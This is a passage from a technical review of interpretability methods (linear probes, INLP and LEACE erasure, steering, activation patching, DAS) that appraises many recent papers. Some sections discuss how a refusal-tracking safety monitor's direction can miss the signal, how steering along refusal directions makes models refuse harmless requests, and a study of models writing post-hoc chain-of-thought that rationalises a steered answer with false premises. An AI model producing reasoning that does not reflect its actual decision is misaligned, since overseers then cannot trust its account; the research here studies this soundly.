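On Parity and $S_3$, removing a single direction had reduced the small models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Jiang concludes that the models do rely on representations that had seemed to have no effect. The contrast may be smaller, because an appendix gives single-direction losses on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which Jiang does not reconcile with the 4.9%. The refit results do not depend on which figures are right.

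Almost all the Parity and $S_3$ tests take place at the last layer, and the probe's target is the label that the model has to output. Only a final normalisation and the output layer follow, so a model that answers correctly must be using information about the answer at this point. The tasks are therefore a good check on the method, because a near-zero loss from removing one direction has to be a false negative. But they are poor evidence on whether models generally use what probes can decode, since here the models could hardly avoid using it.

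Information can remain decodable even when removing directions causes a large loss in the model's accuracy. In the LSTM trained on Parity, a new probe still reached 0.859 after INLP had removed 100 directions, yet the model lost nearly all of its accuracy. The probe could be trained on the remaining directions, whereas the model's output layer was fixed.

On Dyck-2, removing 100 random directions was itself destructive, so Jiang also compares the models after removing 32. The small transformer then lost 0.829 with the probe directions removed and 0.038 with random ones removed, a much clearer difference than with 100. The random subspaces have the same dimension as the probe's but may contain a different amount of the activation. Fadnavis and colleagues' control has the same weakness.

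INLP reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs, so Jiang treats the pretrained losses as lower bounds on the loss that complete erasure would cause. That is reasonable if complete erasure means deleting more directions, but removing only the label information could cause a smaller loss, because the hundreds of deleted directions also carry other information. The results also varied widely between seeds. For example, the Pythia loss on Parity was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

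One small Mamba run gave the opposite result. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe predicted parity with 0.514 accuracy, close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. The edit was at the last layer, so if the output layer is linear, as is usual, it should have done about as badly as the probe. The final normalisation may have turned a nonlinear trace of parity into a linear one, or the probe may have missed a weak signal, so the result does not establish that the model did not need the decodable signal. A new probe at the input to the output layer would help to distinguish these two explanations.

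### Faults in the instrument

Jiang also describes three ways in which a single-direction ablation can go wrong before anyone interprets its result.

Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To use the probe's weights on the original activations, they have to divide each weight by the same standard deviation, which enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. The activations may then vary very little along the probe direction. In the pretrained Mamba trained on Parity, they varied no more on average along the probe direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% loss from removing the probe direction is uninformative. Jiang does not interpret a single-direction ablation unless the activations vary at least three times as much along the probe direction as along a random one.

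When probes at several layers tie for the highest accuracy, the choice of layer can depend on the seed. On Dyck-2, probes reached 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. The small Mamba lost 12 to 14% when the seed selected the third layer and nothing when it selected the fourth. To handle ties, Jiang takes the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the maximum. Even without ties, the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the most sensitive to removal. In Pythia-160M on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

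The last fault is to train the probe on one set of activations and edit another. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Code that stores only the earlier stream is one block behind. In Pythia, the standard software returns the final layer's activations after normalisation, while an ablation usually edits them before it. The code runs without an error in both cases.

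### Erasing a property with one projection

INLP needs many rounds because it removes the directions given by probe weights. In the two-coordinate example with correlated noise, projecting out the probe direction leaves the classes partly separated. Projecting out the mean difference leaves no separation, because the second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. In Jiang's example, the mean difference is $(1, 1)$, and removing it deletes both copies of the label.

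This works more generally. Belrose and colleagues prove that two conditions are equivalent:

- every class has the same mean activation;
- no linear predictor of the class achieves a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, whichever convex loss one uses (the loss in logistic regression is one example).

To see why equal means are enough, take a linear predictor $b + w^\top h$ and a convex loss $L$. For a convex function, the average loss is never less than the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). With $p_z$ for the frequency of class $z$ and $\mu_z$ for its mean,

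$$\mathbb{E}[L(b + w^\top h, z)] \ge \sum_z p_z\, L(b + w^\top \mu_z, z).$$

If all the means equal $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting $b + w^\top\mu$, so the weights do no better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference gives a lower logistic loss than the best constant prediction.

Projecting out the difference between the class means is therefore enough to erase a two-way property linearly. This narrows the conclusion in Jiang's subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", because the refit results only show that removing one *probe* direction is not such a test. Parity has two classes, so a single mean-difference projection would have equalised their means, and it would have been a cleaner test than INLP, which removed up to 100 directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around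 the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on gender in word vectors. One mean projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less.

LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues propose, also equalises the means but makes the smallest edit that can do so. Its formula is

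$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlations. $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the activations as a whole, the formula simplifies to

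$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction measures the property with the filter $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which has the same direction as the linear probe derived earlier. LEACE then subtracts that amount along the pattern $\delta$, the mean difference. In the correlated-noise example, this replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second, plus a constant. This keeps the part of the first coordinate that is predictable from the second and removes the part that carries sentiment. The mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for mean ablation along $\delta$.

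The conclusion of an amnesic probing experiment depends heavily on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' tests on BERT. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each edit and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any edit was 94.12%.

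| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

INLP used between 240 and 779 projections, and for two of the three properties it did less damage than random projections. The other methods used 12 to 45 and always did more damage than their random controls. Their results support Elazar and colleagues' view that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing fine-grained part of speech causes a 23-point drop with LEACE, compared with about 80 points with INLP.

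### What survives linear erasure

A linear eraser leaves nonlinear information behind. Suppose a coordinate is 0 on unfavourable reviews and $-1$ or $1$, equally often, on favourable ones. Both classes have a mean of 0, but squaring the coordinate reveals the class of every review. An MLP layer can approximate the square, so the language model could still use this signal. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every possible nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

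*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, so even a linear score can remain informative. For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 on 90% of favourable reviews, $-9$ on the other 10%, and 0 on all unfavourable reviews. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from the coordinate, and refitting the same kind of probe would miss the remaining information. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly.

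Erasure is also guaranteed only for the population used to compute the class means. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be undecodable across a whole set of biographies and still be decodable among the nurses. A confound in the reference set can cause a similar failure. Suppose sentiment shifts one coordinate by 1, but the favourable reviews in the reference set are longer, which shifts a second coordinate by 3. The mean difference is $(1, 3)$, and projecting it out makes the class means equal on that set. On reviews of equal length, the class means differ by $(1, 0)$, and the same projection leaves a difference of $(0.9, -0.3)$, which is 95% as large as the original.

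The same could happen with a safety monitor that tracks refusal, if the harmful prompts in its training set were also more formal than the harmless ones. Its direction might detect refusals well, and adding a large multiple of it might change the model's behaviour, yet removing it might leave most of the refusal signal in place. Researchers should therefore refit the probe on the prompts they use to measure the behaviour, and preferably try a nonlinear probe too.

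Later layers can also recover a property that an edit removed from an earlier one. After Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers could have recovered the part of speech from a nonlinear trace or from information at other token positions.

Belrose and colleagues erase the property at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the next layer and fit the next eraser there, because each edit changes what later layers receive. For part of speech in LLaMA 7B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the language-modelling loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the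 2.90 from predicting tokens by frequency alone, which suggests heavy side effects. LEACE also had side effects in Pythia 6.9B, where it raised the loss to 3.57, compared with 2.66 from token frequencies alone.

### Removing directions or removing attention

Researchers can also stop information from reaching an activation instead of erasing it afterwards. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares the two methods in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models complete bracket sequences, usually with 20 kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and produce the closing bracket of the same kind.

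Probes partly recovered the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues tested attention with a knockout, which sets one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax so that no information passes between the two positions. Blocking attention from the closing position to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

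The authors conclude that the models depend on where attention goes rather than on the decodable directions. The knockout result is convincing, but the two interventions remove different things. A knockout blocks everything the opening bracket would send, including the bracket's kind, which determines the answer. Depth and distance do not determine the kind of bracket, so a null result from removing their directions is less surprising.

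The kind of bracket is a better comparison. A probe on the residual stream identified it with 100% accuracy, and ablating that probe's direction had a much smaller effect than the knockout. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the information in the attention pattern, not in the residual stream. But attention passes information on by writing it to the residual stream, and after the last attention layer the output has to come from there. In their patching experiment, restoring the activation at the closing position just after that layer recovered the correct answer every time. The ablation probably left much of the information in place, because separating 20 kinds of bracket can take up to 19 directions. They don't report refitting a probe after the ablation to check.

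Unusually, removing a random eight-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on distance by 0.485, while removing one aligned with the distance probe lowered it by only 0.015. In a 64-dimensional activation, a random subspace of that size overlaps with most of what the output depends on, and the probe's subspace apparently overlaps with much less.

These directions may still matter earlier in the computation. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine where the model attends. Attention to the correct opening bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the number of dimensions. They report no random control for this test. The residual-stream ablation appears to act on the output of the final block, after the model has attended to the bracket, so it could not have detected an effect on attention.

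## Adding a direction and measuring the response

Steering changes a signal's value instead of removing it, to test whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If a direction carries the sentiment signal that the model uses to classify reviews, moving a favourable review's coordinate along that direction to an unfavourable value should lower the margin of "great" over "terrible".

### Two ways to steer

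Let $m_{\text{own}}$ be the average coordinate of the input's own class and $m_{\text{other}}$ the average of the opposite class. One way to steer is to add a fixed vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{own}})\,d.$$

A strength of $\alpha = 1$ moves the coordinate by the full gap between the class averages. The other way is to set the coordinate to the opposite class's average:

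$$h' = h + (m_{\text{other}} - d^\top h)\,d.$$

This is the mean-ablation formula with the opposite class's average in place of the overall one.

In the earlier example, the coordinate averages 12 on favourable reviews and 8 on unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. For a favourable review with a coordinate of 13, adding the full gap between the means (here −4) gives 9, and setting the coordinate to the unfavourable mean gives 8. Setting removes the differences between reviews of the same class, which adding preserves, but it always gives the coordinate a value that ordinary inputs produce. Adding lets the researcher vary the strength of the intervention, which makes it more informative but also easier to misuse.

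### Strength in units of the class gap

Published strengths are hard to compare because researchers use different units. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 in Llama 3.2 1B to change how the models answered questions about fictional places. Each strength multiplies a vector of length 1, so it depends partly on the size of the model's activations.

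Steering strengths are easier to interpret as multiples of the gap between the two classes. In Gemma, prompts about fictional and real entities differ by 49.8 at layer 25 along the direction that Galeone and colleagues use for detection, so a strength of 15 is 0.3 gaps. But they add the vector at six successive layers, which brings the total to about 1.8 gaps by the last one. Steering at many layers or tokens can turn a small nominal strength into a large edit.

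The spread within each class also matters, because the gap alone does not show whether a value is unusual. In the sentiment example, a strength of 2 moves the average favourable review to 4, four standard deviations below the unfavourable average. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 1, unfavourable reviews would often have coordinates near 4.

### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the margin or the flip rate against the strength. The table shows why a single large dose isn't enough, using a favourable review with a margin of $+3$ in two invented models. In model A, the margin falls by 2 for every gap. In model B, the coordinate has no effect unless it drops below 6, which hardly ever happens on ordinary reviews. Below that point, the margin falls by 1 for each further unit.

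| Strength in gaps | Coordinate | Margin in model A | Margin in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | +3 | +3 |
| 1 | 8 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The models give the same result when the shift is three gaps, although model B does not use the coordinate when it processes normal reviews. Their results differ after a shift of one gap, which gives the coordinate an ordinary unfavourable value. An effect that appears only with large shifts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the signal.

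Model A's response at a strength of one gap would not show up in the flip rate, because the answer stays the same. If steering lowers every margin by $s$ per gap, the flip rate at strength $\alpha$ is the share of inputs whose margin is below $\alpha s$. A sharp jump in the flip rate may only mean that the inputs had similar margins before steering.

This may explain a sharp threshold in one of Galeone and colleagues' experiments. Gemma 2 2B normally wraps JSON output in a markdown code fence. They steered it along the output matrix's row for an opening brace minus its row for the fence marker. At strengths below 2.5 every reply kept the fence, and above 3.5 none did. The prompts were 32 simple arithmetic questions, so their margins were probably close together. The result is also weak evidence about how the model chooses a format, because the direction raises the brace's logit relative to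 the fence marker's almost by construction, and they added it in the last six layers.

Another problem with very large doses is that the model gives nearly the same next-token prediction for every input. The model rescales the final activation before computing the logits, so if the added vector is much longer than the original activation, the result points almost entirely along $d$.

If steering along a direction changes the model's answer, even when the change is no larger than those seen in ordinary inputs, then later layers are sensitive to that direction. This doesn't show that they rely on it for ordinary inputs. For example, suppose a second coordinate always has the opposite value and the output layer adds the two. They cancel on ordinary reviews, but steering only one of them leaves a remainder that changes the answer.

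### Changing the language of a reply

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, between English and Chinese and between English and Spanish. To find a direction at each layer, Srivastav ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents through the model. Of the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, Srivastav chose the one that best separated the two languages. The paper gives steering strength as a multiple of the gap between the two languages' activations along that direction. The English–Chinese tests used 500 other sentence pairs as prompts and measured the share of Chinese characters in the reply.

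| Prompt language | Layer of Qwen steered | Strength in gaps | Chinese share before | Chinese share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.949 |
| English | 18 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.994 |
| English | 24 (last) | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.981 |
| Chinese | 18 | 2 | 0.890 | 0.003 |
| Chinese | 18 | 5 | 0.890 | 0.001 |

Random directions of the same length had little effect, with Chinese shares of 0.027 on English prompts and 0.866 on Chinese ones at layer 18 and a strength of 5. The sample replies at moderate strengths are fluent, so the edits did not simply break the model. But except at the last layer, the best strengths are between 2 and 5 gaps, which puts the coordinate well beyond the target language's average. The outcome is also measured over a whole reply rather than one answer token. Once the model has produced a few Chinese words, their presence in the context makes further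 Chinese more likely, so a modest push at the start can have a large final effect.

Srivastav also ablated the direction by setting its coordinate to the average over both languages. On Chinese prompts, this made no difference in the early and middle layers, although steering towards English worked in the middle layers. Srivastav suggests that the model stores language partly redundantly. The change may also have been too small, since moving from the Chinese average to the overall average covers only half the distance between the Chinese and English averages.

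At the last layer, the same ablation reduced the Chinese share to 0.176. Srivastav concludes that English is the model's default once the language signal is gone. However, steering an English prompt by half a gap at that layer moves the coordinate to roughly the same midpoint as the ablation, and the replies were then 98% Chinese. If the averages from the United Nations text also hold for the test prompts, the midpoint doesn't favour English in general.

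### Steering an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked whether models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They computed the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" cases at the last token before the reasoning. On three of the four tasks, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00. On logical deduction, where the written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88.

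They then tested questions the model had originally answered correctly, adding multiples of the mean difference at every token it generated. The conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this flipped over 50% of the answers. The full paper says that steering "often" flips answers, and that it did so more than random directions of equal length in every combination of model and task.

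These flip rates should be compared with 50% rather than zero, because a model that loses track of the question and guesses will change half of its correct yes-or-no answers. The random directions did level off at about that rate. A higher rate shows that the direction pushes towards a particular answer. That push could still be a blanket preference for "no", so the experiment steers the "yes" questions towards "no" and the "no" questions towards "yes".

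The edits are also large. Cox and colleagues multiplied the raw mean difference between the classes by strengths from 2 to 20, in steps of 2, so even the smallest edit was twice the gap between the classes. They therefore didn't test an edit of the size that would move the coordinate from one class's usual value to the other's. The size of the gap is itself uncertain, because they measured it at one token before the reasoning and applied it to all the tokens after that one. At high strengths many replies had no readable answer, and most of the sweeps ended early because of this.

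Cox and colleagues argue that steering does more than cause a general breakdown in reasoning. In one case, a model justified the steered answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Such coherent errors suggest that the direction carries meaning, but they are a minority in the sample the researchers used to check their automated judge. Of 200 flipped answers, the judge initially classed 47 as coherent arguments from false premises and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

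The edit also covers the tokens where the model states its final answer, so it may directly make an answer word more likely without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the addition before the final-answer phrase. The same method flipped very few answers in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, even on the one task where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9.

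### A carry signal with no measurable effect

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, set the coordinate instead of adding to it. The model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, solves addition problems, and the probe predicts whether a column receives a carry. Dalton tested two versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training.

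The test used 73 problems in which switching one carry would change exactly one digit of the result. Dalton set the carry coordinate to the opposite class's average at a single token and layer. The outcome was the log probability of the whole answer with the switched carry minus that of the whole correct answer. Compared with random directions and steps of the same size, steering changed this difference by 0.004 in the first version (95% interval −0.003 to 0.012) and −0.002 in the second (−0.009 to 0.005). The highest value in either interval would raise the odds of the switched answer by only about 1.2%.

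The result is precise for this edit, but the probe was not very accurate. At the end of the prompt it was right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common label. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, another place where Dalton steered, it scored 57% and 61%. A direction that barely detects the carry is unlikely to control it. After the edit, the model can also recompute the carry from the digits at other positions.

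The choice of site may also matter. In another test, Dalton copied the complete activations of eight tokens at layer 27 from a problem with the opposite carry. This never produced the expected answer on 64 held-out pairs. Because the test copied complete activations, the probe's direction can't explain the failure. Dalton notes that the results do not rule out a carry signal spread over several tokens or layers.

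### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch, but uses "decodable" in a different sense. Nadaf reads intermediate activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to them. An answer counts as decodable if its token ranks in the top ten for more than 10% of examples at some layer. This test uses no trained probe, and its target is the answer itself rather than a property of the input.

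The steering vectors are function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a country's capital. Nadaf computed each one by taking the average activation on prompts with 15 correct demonstrations and subtracting the average on prompts with 15 wrong ones. The study covers 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reports accuracy at the best layer and strength. A task counts as steerable if this accuracy exceeds 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable, and 1 was neither. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering gave 88.0% accuracy on capitals, while the lens decoded the answer in at most 5.6% of cases.

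A vector for the task unsurprisingly does not reveal the answer, because the same vector has to work for France and Japan and so can't point towards Paris. Part of the gap probably also comes from the scoring. Nadaf accepts a steered answer if the right word appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens is scored on a specific next token. After the last layer, the lens gives the model's real next-token scores, so with steering on it should show the capital about as often as the model outputs it, but the highest reading was 0.078.

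Stronger decoders recovered some of the missing answers. According to the conference abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer resolved 1 of 14 cases. A small neural probe resolved 5 of 10, and no decoder resolved the other 5. The experiments do not try to decode the class or the task that the vector represents, so they do not show that a direction can control a classification when a probe cannot read the class.

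### Measuring the classification itself

In their main experiment, Galeone and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", where the right response is to say that there is no such place. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated 50 questions about fictional entities from 50 about real ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

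They compare these detection directions with a refusal direction, which they built from the output matrix's rows for words like "cannot". The refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with a detection direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". They then rotated the cautious-word direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. With the rotated direction, refusals on new questions rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. They did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions, so these results do not show that the rotation helped. In a smaller trial with 20 fictional entities, the refusal rate was 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one.

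Another problem is that the probe classifies entities as fictional or real, but the experiment measures refusals. A model could represent Norlandia as fictional and still make up a capital for it, so a direction might control that classification without controlling whether the model refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to measure a model's judgment of harmfulness directly. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of harmful and harmless requests. They computed a refusal direction from refused and accepted requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Adding either direction made Llama 3 8B refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and all of them with the refusal direction. The two directions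 therefore seem to have the same effect when only refusals are measured.

To separate them, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that considers the request harmful therefore has to reply with a word of agreement, which reverses the usual link between judgment and wording.

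In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". This is easier to explain if the refusal direction mainly shifts the model between words of refusal and words of agreement than if it represents harm. Zhao and colleagues report similar results in two other models and with other wordings of the question.

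The harmfulness direction produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, so a general push towards refusal words cannot explain its effects. For fictional places, the equivalent test would be to steer the model and ask it whether Norlandia exists.

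## Copying a signal from another input

In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses the strength of the edit. Activation patching instead copies the new value from a second input, so the size of the edit is the difference between the values the model produces for the two texts.

### The procedure

Take the favourable review ("incredible", "enjoyed") as the base and the unfavourable one ("horrible", "hated") as the source.

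1. Run the model on the source review and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base review, and record the margin and the activations.
3. Run it on the base review again. At the chosen site, replace all or part of the activation with the saved one, then let the remaining layers finish as usual.
4. Compare the new margin with the margins of the two ordinary runs.

Whole-state patching copies the source activation $h_s$ in full, while directional patching adds only $d\,d^\top(h_s - h_b)$ to the base activation $h_b$. If the coordinate along $d$ is 13 on the base review and 7.5 on the source, the patch changes it by −5.5. For another pair, with coordinates of 11 and 9, the patch changes it by −2. Steering by the gap between the class averages would change both base coordinates by −4.

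Whole-state patching needs no direction, which makes it a useful reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying every position of one layer gives exactly the total effect $T$ if the two texts have the same length. The later layers then receive the same input as in the source run. This is a good check on the code, but it doesn't show where in the layer the signal is.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

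A patched coordinate's value comes from a real input, but the rest of the activation comes from a different one. At the adjective, the base activation also encodes the word "incredible", so the patch combines that word with the sentiment coordinate of "horrible". Perhaps no review produces that combination.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ and the base at $(0, r)$, copying the first coordinate gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that copying coordinates eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found that three common interventions, including mean-difference patching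 and a version of DAS, produced activations further from natural ones than natural activations are from one another.

Such a divergence is harmless if the later layers don't respond to it. It can mislead if the odd combination activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate, because the patch may then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

Patching the whole state at one position keeps each activation intact, but it combines positions from different inputs. For example, the activation for "horrible" from one review ends up alongside the activation for "enjoyed" from another, as if the reviewer had enjoyed a horrible movie.

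### Scoring a patch

The normalised effect is the change in the margin divided by the total effect $T$. It is 0 if the patch leaves the margin unchanged and 1 if it moves the margin as far as replacing the whole review does. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In this invented example, that is the source review's answer, and a positive margin favours it.

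| Pair | Base margin | Source margin | Margin after patching | Normalised effect | Source's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | +1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 4 | −5 | +3 | −3 | 0.25 | No |

The patch moves every margin by 2, which is 0.4 of the average total effect of 5. IIA is 50%, but the patch flips the second and third pairs only because their margins were already small.

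A patch can also produce a normalised effect by destroying information. If it removes all information about the review and leaves the margin at 0, the first pair scores 0.6, or 0.4 with base and source exchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns about this false positive and recommends checking the two answers' logits separately. A patch that carries the signal should raise the logit of the source's answer as well as lower the logit of the base's.

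### Choosing the pair and the position

A patch can only trace properties that differ between the two texts, because both activations contain whatever the texts share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language.

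This is why researchers use minimal pairs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares them with an earlier method that adds random noise to the key words' embeddings. In one task, GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In ordinary runs, the attention heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to it in the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the whole margin between the right and wrong names after a name swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the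 information.

The result also depends on which words differ between the two inputs. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and patched single heads, they found at most one of the three main copying heads. When they changed the other two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the test. These earlier experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the dependence on the choice of inputs follows from the method itself.

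The right position to patch depends on the layer. Once attention heads have copied the sentiment to "movie" and the final token, patching the adjective no longer changes the answer. A null result at one position in a late layer may therefore mean only that the information has moved. Researchers usually patch the whole state across layers and positions before they test a direction.

### Restoring and corrupting

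Denoising restores a signal in a corrupted run, and noising corrupts it in a clean one. Both texts in a movie-review pair are ordinary, so either can serve as the clean one. Copying the unfavourable coordinate into the favourable review both corrupts the evidence for "great" and supplies the evidence for "terrible". Patching every pair in both directions is therefore worthwhile.

If copying only the favourable coordinate into the unfavourable review produces "great", that coordinate is sufficient at this site, given everything else in that review. A late site may be sufficient only because its activation already includes the results of earlier steps. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring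 the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Noising shows that the head and both words are also necessary. Similarly, the last token's activation in the last layer determines the answer, whatever property the model used to reach it.

Patching from an input of the opposite class can flip the answer even when the model can do without the signal, because the patch also adds evidence for the other class. In the earlier example, the class averages were 12 and 8. If each unit adds 1 to the margin, then for a typical favourable review with a margin of $+3$, mean ablation sets the coordinate to 10 and reduces the margin to $+1$. Patching sets the coordinate to 8 and reduces the margin to $-1$, which flips the answer. An unchanged answer after patching is more informative about necessity, although a redundant copy of the signal elsewhere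 could also explain it.

### How DAS learns what to copy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search because a network's variables need not line up with its individual neurons. Their smallest example is a network that outputs True only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

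$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers True when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Take $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source. Giving the base the source's first input should change its answer to True. Copying the first hidden unit gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the answer remains False. But copying the coordinate along $d = (0.94, 0.34)$ changes both units by the right amount. The sum becomes 1.88, and the answer is True.

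DAS finds such directions by gradient descent. For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, its parameters are the entries of a matrix $P$ with $k$ perpendicular unit columns, and the patch is

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Each training example consists of a base input, a source input and the answer $y$ that the hypothesis predicts after the swap. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of that answer, averaged over $N$ pairs:

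$$L(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_{b,i},\, h'_i\big).$$

The gradient passes back through the later layers to $P$, while the language model's weights stay frozen. For a single direction in GPT-2 small, training sets 768 numbers. The researcher has to choose $k$, the number of dimensions to copy, or try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a mask, so that the number of dimensions is learned during training.

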